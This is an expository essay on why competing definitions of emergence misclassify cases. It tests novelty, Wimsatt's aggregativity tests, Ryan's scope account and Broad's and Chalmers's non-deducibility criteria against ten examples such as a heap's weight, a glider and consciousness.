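# Why definitions of emergence conflict

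## What do people call emergent, and what should a definition do?

Emergence occurs when a system of many parts has properties or behaviour that the parts lack and that seem to go beyond them. Philosophers and scientists apply the word to tornadoes, ant colonies, traffic jams, the wetness of water, the shine of gold and the human mind, but not to the weight of a sack of potatoes. Usage varies in less clear cases, and no agreed definition settles them. In *Emergence*, a survey that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) finds no consensus on what emergence is, how to define it or why it matters, and quotes the computer scientist John Holland, who doubted that the topic would ever "submit meekly to a concise definition".

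The main problem with definitions of emergence is that they misclassify cases, not that they are vague. Several are exact, and some are mathematical, but each of these gets some cases wrong when applied literally. A definition is too broad if it includes cases that people would not call emergent and too narrow if it excludes cases that they would, and some definitions are both.

### Ten test cases

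Ten cases are enough to distinguish the main definitions of emergence: the weight of a heap, a deck of cards, an XOR gate, the temperature of a gas, a magnet, a glider in the Game of Life, a flock, a program written line by line, random noise, and consciousness.

Weight is the clearest example of a property that people don't call emergent. A heap of stones weighs as much as all its stones together, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* uses weight as its standard example of a resultant property, one that follows simply from the properties of the parts. McKenzie puts volume, charge and the number of atoms in the same class, but adds in a footnote that even mass is not strictly additive, since the energy that binds particles together changes the total.

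In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2002) also quickly dismisses decks of cards and XOR gates as examples. Both have properties that none of their parts has. A deck can be in order, which a single card cannot. An XOR gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and none of the simpler gates inside it computes XOR. Chalmers assumes that nobody means this by emergence, because the gate's behaviour follows so obviously from its parts.

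The program is harder to classify. Calling the computations of a program in COBOL, an old business language, emergent feels wrong to Chalmers because the programmer put all the complexity in by hand. Yet one of his core examples of emergence is that a certain operating system overloads at around 35 users, and people wrote that system line by line too. Noise is similarly hard to classify. Chalmers dismisses it as complex but uninteresting, but McKenzie describes the random jitter of a particle in a fluid as emerging from deterministic collisions.

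The glider, a pattern of five live cells in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, has the best claim to be called emergent. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules cover only single cells and their neighbours. Yet the glider regains its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal, so it moves across the grid although no cell moves. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) counts gliders among the emergent objects that anyone running the game recognises at once. But as Chalmers points out, gliders can be derived from the rules and the starting position by calculation, so a definition that requires emergent things not to be derivable in this way excludes them.

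People readily call flocks emergent but are less sure why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists flocking among patterns that are hard to predict from the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* instead uses flocks to illustrate group behaviour that does not arise by adding up what the members do.

Writers disagree about whether temperature is emergent. In an ideal gas, a simplified gas whose particles do not interact, temperature measures the particles' average energy of motion. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) calls it emergent because no molecule has a temperature. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* treats the gas laws as just the laws of motion in averaged form, and reserves the word for irreversibility, the fact that processes in gases run only one way. An average is about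 as simple a function of the parts as a sum is. Anyone who accepts temperature as emergent but rejects weight because it is a sum has to explain why dividing a sum by the number of molecules makes the result emergent.

Magnets are hard to classify for a related reason. Each iron atom is a tiny magnet. In a hot bar the atoms point in all directions and their magnetism cancels out, but below a critical temperature they line up and the bar attracts nails. The bar's total magnetism is a sum, like its weight, yet the change of state is a favourite example of emergence among physicists because a slight cooling produces a new kind of behaviour. McKenzie recounts a dispute between the physicists Rudolf Peierls and Philip Anderson over whether ordinary magnets belong with the standard cases of broken symmetry, in which a system settles into a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it.

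Chalmers holds that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, meaning that facts about it do not follow, even in principle, from facts about the parts and their laws. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, grants that possibility but adds that these facts might only seem not to follow because of our present ignorance. Many writers call consciousness emergent but mean different things by the word.

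### Describing one system twice

Asking whether a whole goes beyond its parts requires two descriptions of the same system. A micro description gives the parts and their rules, and a macro description gives properties of the whole. What counts as micro or macro depends on the question. Bedau notes that a cell is the macro level for someone studying its molecules and the micro level for someone studying the organism. The link between the two descriptions is usually a coarse-graining, a rule that assigns many micro states to one macro state and so discards detail.

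For example, two fair coins tossed together have four equally likely micro states: HH, HT, TH and TT. If we count only the number of heads and ignore which coin showed what, HT and TH merge, leaving three macro states (no heads, one, two). Similarly, an enormous number of molecular arrangements correspond to each temperature reading.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a state is before anyone observes it. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. One fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two have 2 bits. The number of heads on two coins can be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Counting heads therefore loses half a bit, because half the time exactly one coin shows heads and we can't tell from the count which coin it is.

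Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities X and Y, it is I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Between the two coins it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, since knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. Between the first coin and the number of heads it is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 bits, since a count of zero or two determines how the first coin landed, but a count of one does not.

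Suppose someone instead records only whether the coins match. This is also a coarse-graining of the pair, and its mutual information with the first coin is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The coins are the same as before, but the measured relation between whole and part has changed because the macro description has changed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) generalizes this point using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them: the same micro description can lead to different judgements under different coarse-grainings, so a judgement of emergence holds only relative to a chosen coarse-graining and attribute. A definition that doesn't mention these choices is incomplete.

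*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) proposes a sensible restriction on that choice. Coarse-graining a system and then running the macro rules should give the same result as running the micro rules and then coarse-graining. The motion of a body's centre of mass passes this test, which is why astronomers can plot a planet's orbit without tracking every rock in it.

Supervenience is a weaker link between the levels. It means that the whole cannot change unless the parts change. With two coins, the number of heads cannot change unless a coin turns over, although both coins can turn over (HT to TH) without changing the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a strict version. One family of properties supervenes on another if, necessarily, anything with a property from the first family also has some property from the second such that anything with that second property must have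 the first. Supervenience does not distinguish between the ten items on the list. The heap's weight supervenes on the stones just as the flock's shape supervenes on the birds. Even Chalmers, who denies that physical facts entail facts about consciousness, finds it plausible that in the actual world duplicating a brain state would also duplicate the conscious state.

### From Mill to complexity science

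In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways in which causes combine, a distinction that later writers kept redrawing. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted in turn, so their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. In chemistry, the joint effect is not such a sum. Water, for example, shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Mill called the laws of such combinations heteropathic, and thought that adding up separate actions would never amount to the action of a living body.

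The critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in 1875. In *Resultants and Emergents*, he describes a resultant as a sum or difference of the forces at work and says it can be traced in its components. An emergent arises from its components "in a form which does not display the agents in action". Lewes treated the label as provisional. He counted water as an emergent, but only until a mathematical formula could express how it forms, which he thought might one day happen. On this view, a thing can stop being emergent because chemists have learned more about how it forms.

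The British emergentists of the 1920s, including Samuel Alexander, C. Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad, pictured nature in layers, with new qualities appearing at the level of life and again at the level of mind. They took a position between mechanists, who expected physics and chemistry to explain organisms completely, and vitalists, who believed a special principle directed organisms. Alexander asked his readers to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", as facts that cannot be explained. Broad gave the movement its most developed statement in 1925, defining emergent qualities as those that nobody could deduce from the parts.

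British emergentism then faded. The usual explanation, which the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made standard in 1992 and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats in outline, is that quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond and so took away the emergentists' best example. Hilbert and Sartenaer reject this in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. In the writings of the period, they found no sign that anyone saw quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and they found many authors who thought the two were compatible. Niels Bohr held that the existence of life was an elementary fact that biology could not explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer instead attribute the decline to philosophers, above all the logical empiricists, who wanted a single unified science.

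They make a good case about what people said at the time. But quantum chemistry may still have damaged emergentism, since water had been its main example since Mill, and by Lewes's own standard water would no longer count as emergent once there was a worked-out theory of the chemical bond. One of the criticisms they collect matters whichever history is right. Depending on how the emergentists rescued their idea from contradiction, emergents were either everywhere or so rare that they looked like a metaphysical fancy. The complaint that definitions of emergence are too broad or too narrow is therefore about a century old.

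Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) brought the idea back to physics. Anderson accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denies that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He illustrates this with a series of molecules. Ammonia is a lopsided pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. A truly stable state of ammonia is therefore an equal mixture of both forms and is not lopsided, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, heavier still, does not flip at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its twist for good. The same laws govern the whole series, but as the molecules get bigger, they stop showing the symmetry of those laws. Anderson's other favourite example is superconductivity, the flow of current without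 resistance. Physicists had every law they needed for 30 years before they explained it.

Researchers in complexity science then took over the word. They study systems in which many simple parts interact, such as cellular automata and neural networks. Bedau remarks that they describe their models as emergent so regularly that the whole field could be called the science of emergence. Some in the field dislike this, and *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) calls it a great disservice to sell complexity science by mystifying emergence.

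### Dependence and autonomy

Bedau reduces the competing notions of emergence to two hallmarks. Emergent phenomena depend on underlying processes, and they are also autonomous from them. Either hallmark is easy to satisfy alone. The weight of a heap depends completely on its stones, and an immaterial soul, if there were one, would be fully autonomous. Bedau compares requiring both at once to viewing something as both transparent and opaque.

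Dependence and autonomy conflict when either is defined strictly. If dependence means that the micro facts settle every macro fact, and that a good enough calculator could derive the macro facts from them, it is hard to see what the whole contributes. If autonomy means that the whole has powers which nothing in the parts explains, then dependence means only that the whole and its parts always occur together, and the view moves towards dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate things. Stephen Pepper raised this dilemma in 1926, and Jaegwon Kim developed a more elaborate version late in the twentieth century.

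Sartenaer, in *Sixteen Years Later*, describes how a definition can avoid outright contradiction by letting an emergent be continuous with its basis in one respect and discontinuous in another. Water, for example, can consist only of hydrogen and oxygen while its liquidity still has no adequate explanation in terms of them. But somebody has to choose the respects, and much of the conflict between definitions starts there, because each choice yields a different definition. If autonomy requires only that the parts lack the property, the deck of cards counts as emergent, whereas if the whole must bring new causal powers into the world, at most consciousness does.

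### How a counterexample works

McKenzie's examples show that defining a property as emergent if it arrives with a sudden jump is both too broad and too narrow. A liquid's density drops abruptly when it boils, yet McKenzie sees no qualitative difference between liquid and gas, since a path through other pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other without a jump. Glasses, meanwhile, acquire new properties gradually as they cool.

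Someone defending a definition against a counterexample can reply that the case does not really meet the criterion, or that common usage is wrong about it, as it was when people called whales fish. Bedau instead denies that there is a single everyday concept to capture, and is willing to invent a new one if it serves science. McKenzie suggests that emergence may be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which share overlapping similarities but no common feature. Chalmers (1990) had the same idea in *Thoughts on emergence*. These replies are fair, but their drawbacks are more serious when a definition contradicts everyone, for example by counting the weight of a heap as emergent, than when it contradicts one side of a live dispute, such as the one over temperature.

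A definition of emergence should not let in too much. As Sartenaer explains, calling a phenomenon emergent should add something non-trivial to what we know about it, and the label is empty if everything emerges, from quantum systems to ecosystems. His example is a wall of a thousand one-kilogram bricks. Even the most radical reductionist would agree that the wall weighs a ton although no brick does. McKenzie is much less worried about having many cases and finds emergent phenomena in nearly every science. That is compatible with Sartenaer's warning as long as the definition excludes something, and the brick wall is a good candidate. A definition that requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack would not exclude it.

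## Is a property emergent whenever the parts lack it?

The simplest definition calls a property of a whole emergent if the parts lack it. Gold's shine qualifies because no single gold atom shines. McKenzie applies this novelty criterion to every science, and counts repeated steps as well as interacting parts so that it also covers the Game of Life. In his textbook *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice* (1981), Peter Checkland adds that emergent properties are meaningless in the language of the lower level, as "flocking" is when applied to a single bird. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, quotes Checkland's definition as a clear statement of the standard view.

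Bedau gives a more careful version, which he calls nominal emergence. A macro property is nominally emergent if it is the kind of property that the micro parts cannot have. A micelle, which is a cluster of soap-like molecules, can be permeable, but its molecules can't, so permeability is nominally emergent. Mass and location are not, because the molecules have them too.

Under the simple definition, the weight of Sartenaer's brick wall is emergent, and Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, makes the same point about a person who weighs 70 kg. Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Emergent Properties*, notes that pressure and volume also trivially count as emergent, and asks why anyone should care. Bedau's wording avoids counting the wall's weight as emergent because it refers to kinds of property, and weight is one kind, whatever the amount. But Bedau has no general theory of which kinds of property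 only wholes can have, and grants that nominal emergence assumes we can already pick them out.

The word "part" causes the opposite problem. Kistler requires that no part of a thing with an emergent property has that property too. But half a gold bar still shines, and half a flock is usually still a flock. Taken strictly, the condition excludes two of the most popular examples of emergence, unless someone specifies that the parts are atoms and single birds. McKenzie builds such a choice of scale into the definition but finds it hard to say how many parts a system needs. A lump of niobium superconducts, for example, but a few niobium atoms do not. Some physicists hold that emergent properties exist only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Read literally, this implies that no actual system has them.

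### Why McKenzie keeps novelty

McKenzie claims that novelty is a concrete enough definition to be useful, but not that it is the best one. People attach at least twelve other characteristics to emergence, including order, unpredictability and sudden change, and McKenzie admits to having wrongly included some of them in the definition in earlier writings. Once novelty alone defines the word, researchers can ask whether every novel property has a given characteristic, and whether everything with that characteristic is novel. McKenzie's general answer is that nobody has established this either way.

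Some of the examples suggest answers. Physicists predicted that very cold atoms in a dilute gas would behave as one quantum object, called a Bose-Einstein condensate, before anyone produced one. If the condensate is emergent, emergent properties need not surprise scientists. Chaotic systems follow exact rules but produce what looks like noise, so order doesn't seem necessary either. Molecules in an ordinary liquid vibrate at different frequencies from isolated ones. McKenzie still sees nothing novel in the liquid state, so a whole can change its parts without emergence.

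This is a good argument for separating novelty from the other twelve characteristics, but a weaker one for calling novelty "emergence", because a clear test can still pick out the wrong things.

If novelty is enough for emergence, a great many properties are emergent. Bedau's own example is a circle, which has a shape although the points that make it up have none. An XOR gate computes something that none of its components computes. Chalmers objected that on this definition even filing cabinets have plenty of emergent properties. Of the ten test cases, only the weight of the heap clearly doesn't qualify. Temperature, the sorted deck and the program all do. Even noise qualifies, because a long string of digits can be patternless, which a single digit can't be. Whether the magnet qualifies depends on which property is described. Its atoms are magnets too, so magnetism isn't new, but alignment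 is, because only a group of atoms can be aligned with one another.

Bedau calls this breadth the greatest weakness of nominal emergence. The concept includes resultant properties such as a circle's shape, which anyone can infer at once from knowing that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre. Bedau therefore treats nominal emergence as a minimum and adds further conditions.

McKenzie mentions another, tighter definition, which calls a property emergent if the system has it in some states but not when the states of the parts are random. This rightly excludes noise and the heap, which weighs the same however the stones lie. It keeps the magnet, but unfortunately it also keeps the sorted deck, since a shuffled deck is not in order.

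### Wimsatt's four tests

The philosopher William Wimsatt approaches the problem from the other end. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, asks what would make a property a mere aggregate of the properties of the parts, and counts everything else as emergent. An aggregate property does not depend on how the parts are organised. It has to pass four tests:

- Swapping: the property stays the same when the parts change places or when equivalent parts replace them.
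- Size: adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property at most, and never whether the system has it.
- Regrouping: the property survives when someone takes the system apart and reassembles it.
- Linearity: the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

Stones of 2, 3 and 5 kg weigh 10 kg together in any order. Adding a 4 kg stone only raises the total to 14 kg. The total is the same whether we first weigh the 2 and 3 kg stones together or the 3 and 5 kg ones, and no stone makes another heavier. The weight of the heap passes all four tests, so it is not emergent. As Kistler points out, the tests also define what it means for a whole to have "the same kind" of property as its parts, which the novelty criterion left to intuition.

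Wimsatt's example of an emergent property is being an oscillator. When a coil, a capacitor and a resistor are connected in the right way in a closed loop with a voltage source, the current swings back and forth, though none of the components oscillates alone. Swapping the order of the components around the loop makes no difference. But removing the coil stops the oscillation, reassembling the same components without a closed loop gives no oscillator, and the coil and capacitor produce the oscillation only by passing energy to each other. The circuit therefore fails the conditions on size, regrouping and linearity. Engineers can calculate its frequency from its components, and Wimsatt takes this as proof that a property can be both emergent and fully explained. Wimsatt's earlier article *Aggregativity* attributes the same view to most scientists, who call a property emergent if it depends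 on how the parts are organised.

Amplifiers show how easily a property can look like an aggregate. If one amplifier doubles a signal and the next triples it, the pair multiplies it by six in either order. The gains multiply instead of adding, but Wimsatt accepts this because engineers measure gain on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. Real amplifiers, though, have limited power. Suppose the doubling amplifier cannot put out more than 10 volts. If a 4-volt signal goes through it first, the signal becomes 8 volts and then 24. If the tripling amplifier comes first, the signal becomes 12 volts and then only 10, because of the limit. The order therefore matters, as it also does when several amplifiers are wired partly side by side instead of in a single chain.

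Wimsatt's verdicts on some other properties show how few get through:

| Property | Swapping | Size | Regrouping | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Volume | passes with restrictions | passes | passes | fails |
| Critical mass of nuclear fuel | passes with restrictions | fails | passes | fails |
| Stability of a rock pile | fails unless the rocks are identical | fails | fails | fails |
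| Gain of a chain of ideal amplifiers | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The ideal amplifiers don't exist in nature, so mass is the only example left. McKenzie lists volume as a property that is not emergent, but it doesn't qualify, because salt and water take up less room mixed than they did apart. A heap of stones is an even more awkward case. It is the standard example of a thing without emergent properties, yet these tests count its stability as emergent, though not its weight.

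The tests sort the ten cases better than novelty alone does. They exclude temperature in an ideal gas, because the molecules don't interact and their average energy stays the same when they are swapped or regrouped, provided each group is weighted by its size. They exclude the overall statistics of noise for similar reasons. They include the magnet, because each atom's direction depends on its neighbours, and the flock, because birds respond to one another. But they also include the deck, because swapping two cards can ruin its order, and the XOR gate and the program, which depend on their wiring and on the sequence of their instructions. Chalmers wanted to exclude these last three cases, or at least doubted them.

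Wimsatt accepts that this makes emergence the rule, and that almost the only exceptions are quantities covered by the conservation laws of physics, such as momentum, net charge and mass (strictly, mass and energy taken together). Wimsatt concedes that critics could fairly call this a very weak notion of emergence, but argues that it agrees with how scientists classify particular cases, and that the label matters less than which test a property fails, how badly, and for which way of dividing the system into parts. Lewes allowed that scientific progress could shorten the list of emergents, but Wimsatt expects progress to lengthen it, because early theories of a system treat its parts as more independent than they are, and later theories add the missing interactions.

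Kistler objects that no single test is enough. A quartz crystal stays transparent if a few of its molecules change places or are removed, so its transparency passes the tests for swapping parts and changing size, although no molecule is transparent. This does little to weaken Wimsatt's account, because a property needs to fail only one test to be emergent, and transparency fails the linearity test because it depends on how the molecules interact. Kistler also objects that the stones in a heap attract each other by gravity, yet the heap's mass is not emergent. But the linearity test concerns only interactions that affect the property being tested, and the pull between the stones has no noticeable effect on their mass. The more serious problem is still that the tests count every working machine as a case of emergence.

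### Scope and resolution

Ryan blames the confusion on talk of levels. Systems theorists say that emergent properties appear at higher levels, but they tell the levels apart by their emergent properties, so the explanation is circular. Ryan replaces levels with two features of a description, scope and resolution. Its scope is the set of components and the span of time it covers. Its resolution is the smallest difference it can represent. In a photograph, scope would be what is in the frame, and resolution would be the sharpness of the picture. Compared with a micro description, a macro description has a wider scope, a coarser resolution, or both.

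Ryan then argues that coarser resolution can never produce an emergent property. Suppose one description of a gas lists the speed of every molecule and another gives only the temperature. Someone with the list can calculate the temperature by working out the molecules' average energy, a step called coarse-graining. The calculation may be too long for anyone to carry out, but that is a limitation of the observer. Ryan calls such properties "weakly emergent" but, unlike Bedau, does not count them as really emergent.

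The remaining factor is scope. For Ryan, a property is properly emergent if some set of components has it and no smaller selection from that set does, at the same resolution. One example is the single side of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. If the strip is built from a loop of triangles, removing any one of them leaves a band with two sides. The same happens with smaller triangles.

A second example comes from cryptography, where a secret can be split into keys that are useless separately. The secret could be 5 and a random multiplier 3, both between 0 and 6, with all arithmetic done on a seven-hour clock. The first key is 5 + 3 = 8, which is 1 on this clock, and the second is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, which is 4. Anyone with both keys can subtract the first from the second to get the multiplier, 3, and then subtract that from the first key to recover the secret. Someone with only the first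 key learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the seven possible secrets exactly one multiplier would have given a 1. The two keys together determine the secret although neither does alone, and this is true even when no detail about the keys is left out.

Asking for the smallest set that has a property also solves the problem of the gold bar. The shine emerges in the smallest grain of gold that shines, and does not emerge again in every larger lump. Ryan accepts that if a property appears gradually, one can only give upper and lower limits for the size of this set.

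The proposal excludes sums and averages, such as the weight of the heap and the temperature of the gas. It also excludes the statistics of independent random events, because independent components cannot form a larger structure. Growth is excluded too. When virologists wrote of the widespread emergence of bird flu in Asian poultry in 2004, they meant that the virus had spread, but Ryan would use the word only for the mutation that first produced it. The proposal attributes other properties to a larger system. The power to open a door belongs to a key and its lock together, and the smell of ammonia belongs to the gas and a nose together.

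Ryan says that engineers design almost every clock, radio, computer and aeroplane for particular emergent properties, so the XOR gate and the program still count as emergent. Under Ryan's definitions, whether the glider is emergent depends on the choice of micro description. It is properly emergent compared with a single cell or a single moment, because no single cell moves across the grid and no single moment contains any movement. But Ryan also considers an observer who has the whole starting position and the rules and can find the outcome only by running a simulation. In that case, the outcome counts as merely hidden. Replacing levels with scope and resolution is an improvement because it makes the choice of micro description explicit, but it doesn't settle which description to use.

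### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay of 26 August 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, argued that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, covers everything in the universe larger than a quark. We therefore learn about as much from calling a market crash emergent as from saying that it isn't a quark. When readers defended the word by listing things that are emergent, Yudkowsky asked them to name something that isn't. Yudkowsky accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if a detailed model follows, but objected to offering "emergence" itself as the explanation. People who say that intelligence is emergent feel they have learned something, Yudkowsky argued, but they can't predict anything about minds that they couldn't predict before.

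One reader offered superconductivity and magnetism as perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that their absence was just as emergent. Another reader later disputed this, arguing that a lump of metal that doesn't superconduct consists of smaller pieces that don't superconduct either, so the whole adds nothing to its parts. The reader thought the same was true of non-magnetic iron.

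This reply is sound for the superconductor, and it shows that the novelty criterion excludes something, though not much. A lump of metal that doesn't superconduct has ordinary electrical resistance, which a single atom lacks, so the lump is still emergent under another description. The iron is a bad example because the atoms of an unmagnetised bar are still magnets, so being unmagnetised is a property of the whole that the parts lack. A commenter who named gravity gave Yudkowsky a better answer, since a body's gravity is the sum of the gravity of its parts. This is the same kind of case as the heap of stones, and it needs something like Wimsatt's tests to support it.

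Other readers replied that calling something emergent rules out certain explanations of it. A traffic jam might have a simple cause, such as a ten-car pile-up a mile ahead. Calling the jam emergent means that it has no such cause and comes from many drivers reacting to one another. Similarly, people once thought that the queen directed a bee colony, and they still suspect that somebody is behind a rise in prices. On this reading, an emergent pattern is one that nobody designed and no central controller maintains.

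This criterion answers Yudkowsky's objection better than the superconductor does, because it yields a prediction. If a flock has no leader, removing any one bird should leave it flying much as before. The criterion would also exclude any deck that somebody has sorted, as well as the program and the XOR gate, which neither Wimsatt nor Ryan managed to exclude. Combined with Wimsatt's tests, which rule out weight, temperature and noise, it leaves the magnet, the glider, the flock and consciousness, which is close to how people use the word.

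But the combination makes emergence depend on a thing's history. McKenzie contrasts the regular spacing of atoms in a crystal, which arises by itself, with similar spacing in an optical lattice, which a physicist imposes with lasers. A glider that forms by chance is identical to one that a player enters cell by cell, so it would be odd to call only the first one emergent. Ryan rejects the condition because a controller can assemble something with a property that nobody planned. The overloading of Chalmers's operating system seems to be such a case.

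In a later discussion, *The Reality of Emergence*, one participant argues that calling consciousness emergent is informative because many people believe that a soul produces it. That contrast does give the word some content. But Kistler, who requires emergent properties to belong to purely physical systems and to depend entirely on their parts, observes that resultant properties meet these requirements too. The weight of a heap, for example, doesn't require a soul. Another participant suspects the word's defenders of giving a modest definition when someone objects and using a more exciting one otherwise. Anyone who defines emergence by novelty alone is open to this charge, because that definition makes consciousness emergent only in the sense that a filing cabinet is.

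## Must an emergent property be impossible to derive from the parts?

A filing cabinet has properties that its panels lack, but anyone who knows the panels and how they fit together can work those properties out. A stricter criterion counts a property as emergent only if nobody could work it out from the parts, however much they knew about them. C. D. Broad gave this criterion its standard form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), and Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, quotes it in full. Broad considers a whole made of constituents A, B and C in a relation R, written R(A, B, C). Its characteristic properties are emergent under these conditions:

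- All wholes made of the same kinds of constituents in the same kind of relation have the properties.
- A, B and C can also occur in wholes where they stand in a different kind of relation.
- Nobody could deduce the properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

Broad's example is silver chloride. Silver is a shiny metal, chlorine is a greenish gas, and the compound is a white solid that darkens in light. To test whether the compound's properties can be derived from its parts, a chemist may study silver and chlorine separately and in other compounds, such as silver nitrate and table salt, but not in silver chloride itself. Using facts about silver chloride would make the deduction trivial, but if the chemist could use only facts about the isolated elements, even the weight of a heap would be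 emergent, because people learn that weights add up by weighing things together.

Broad thought that the chemist would fail and that greater intelligence would not help. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited mathematical skill, who sees the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. He held that even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without observing a sample.

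The properties are still not a matter of chance. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the result has the same properties. Kim (2006) explains in *Emergence: Core Ideas and Issues* that emergence needs this regularity. If pain accompanied a certain brain state only at random, we would have no reason to say that it emerged from that state rather than another. The requirement also excludes some kinds of noise. Nobody can deduce when a radioactive atom will decay, but as far as physicists know, nothing about the atom determines the moment, so the timing isn't emergent. Broad thought that a separate law determined the properties of silver chloride. He called such laws trans-ordinal because they link one level of nature to another, and he regarded them as ultimate, meaning that they don't follow from anything deeper.

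### How chemistry dropped off the list

Quantum mechanics gave chemists the kind of deduction that Broad thought impossible. The simplest case is the hydrogen molecule, which has two nuclei and two electrons. Each pair of these particles attracts or repels by the same electric force that holds a single hydrogen atom together. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London put these forces into Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, along with a rule about identical electrons already needed for helium atoms. They found that the energy is lowest when the nuclei are a certain distance apart, so two hydrogen atoms bond. Their premises came from isolated parts and from other wholes, as Broad's clause requires.

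Broad could be right only if there were configurational forces, which act only when enough particles come together in the right arrangement. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, calls this a reasonable guess for its time, but points out that classical and quantum physics both need only forces between pairs of bodies. He mentions that the philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri disputes that quantum chemistry refuted the guess, and that another, Robin Hendry, thinks molecular shape still requires such forces. Chemists do usually treat the nuclei as fixed in place while they solve the equations for the electrons, so for large molecules they don't carry out the complete deduction that Broad's archangel would.

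If the deduction works, Lewes would say that the bond in hydrogen stopped being emergent in 1927. Broad can't say that, because his criterion concerns what anyone could deduce in theory, and this did not change in 1927. By his criterion, chemical properties were therefore never emergent, and he was wrong about them, although he was careful to call the law for silver chloride ultimate only "so far as we know".

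Requiring that an emergent property be impossible to derive from the parts makes emergence a fact about the world rather than about our knowledge, but it also makes cases very hard to confirm. A single deduction is enough to show that a property is not emergent, while confirming that it is emergent means ruling out every possible deduction, including those from laws nobody has discovered yet.

### Underivable from what?

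In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued instead that it makes no sense to call a property underivable without saying what one is trying to derive it from. They defined emergence relative to a theory, a way of dividing a whole into parts, and a list of attributes of those parts. A property of the whole is emergent if the theory cannot be used to deduce it from the listed attributes. Emergence then reflects the limits of a theory, and a property may no longer count as emergent under a better one.

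Silver chloride's properties are emergent relative to the chemistry of 1925, but not relative to quantum mechanics if they can be deduced from it. Whether a property is emergent depends just as much on which attributes of the parts are listed. The weight of a heap of stones is emergent relative to a list that gives only the stones' colours and shapes. In Hempel and Oppenheim's own example, the liquidity of water follows at once if the attributes of hydrogen include its tendency to form a transparent liquid with oxygen.

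Butterfield's example is statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of very many particles. Physicists can deduce one version of it from the mechanics of those particles. But some versions include the ergodic hypothesis, which says roughly that an isolated system eventually comes as close as you like to every state its energy allows. This hypothesis does not follow from the general mechanics of the particles, so whether a gas's behaviour is derivable depends on what someone includes in "statistical mechanics".

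Hempel and Oppenheim's definition is exact, and it explains how two people can disagree about whether a compound's property is emergent without either being mistaken. But it doesn't settle which of the ten test cases are emergent, because most are emergent relative to one theory and list of the parts' attributes but not relative to another. It therefore needs a rule for choosing the theory and the list. The obvious rule is to use the true and complete theory and every attribute the parts have, but that returns us to Broad's definition.

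### Strong emergence

Chalmers accepts this and asks what nobody could derive from a complete physics. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from the truths at some lower level. In physics, the low-level truths include the laws and the exact distribution of particles and fields throughout space and time. From these, a being with unlimited powers of calculation could work out where all the molecules are, and then the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. Chalmers thinks it would miss only consciousness and whatever depends on it.

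Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that conscious experience cannot be deduced from physical facts. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. There also seems to be no contradiction in supposing a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Chalmers concludes that nature contains further fundamental laws that connect physical states with conscious ones, much like Broad's trans-ordinal laws. Broad had also treated experience as a special case. He thought that the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia but could not know how it smells.

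In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) finds neither reason convincing. Physicalists, who hold that everything in nature is ultimately physical, need not agree that the scientist knows every physical fact. If experiences are physical states, there may be physical facts that people can know only by having the experience. Wilson also doubts that being able to conceive of the world without consciousness is a good guide to whether it is possible.

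So even the one clear case is disputed. Whether or not it qualifies, the criterion is far too narrow to cover what people call emergent. It excludes gliders, and it also excludes flocks and magnets if their properties can be derived from those of birds and atoms, as Chalmers expects.

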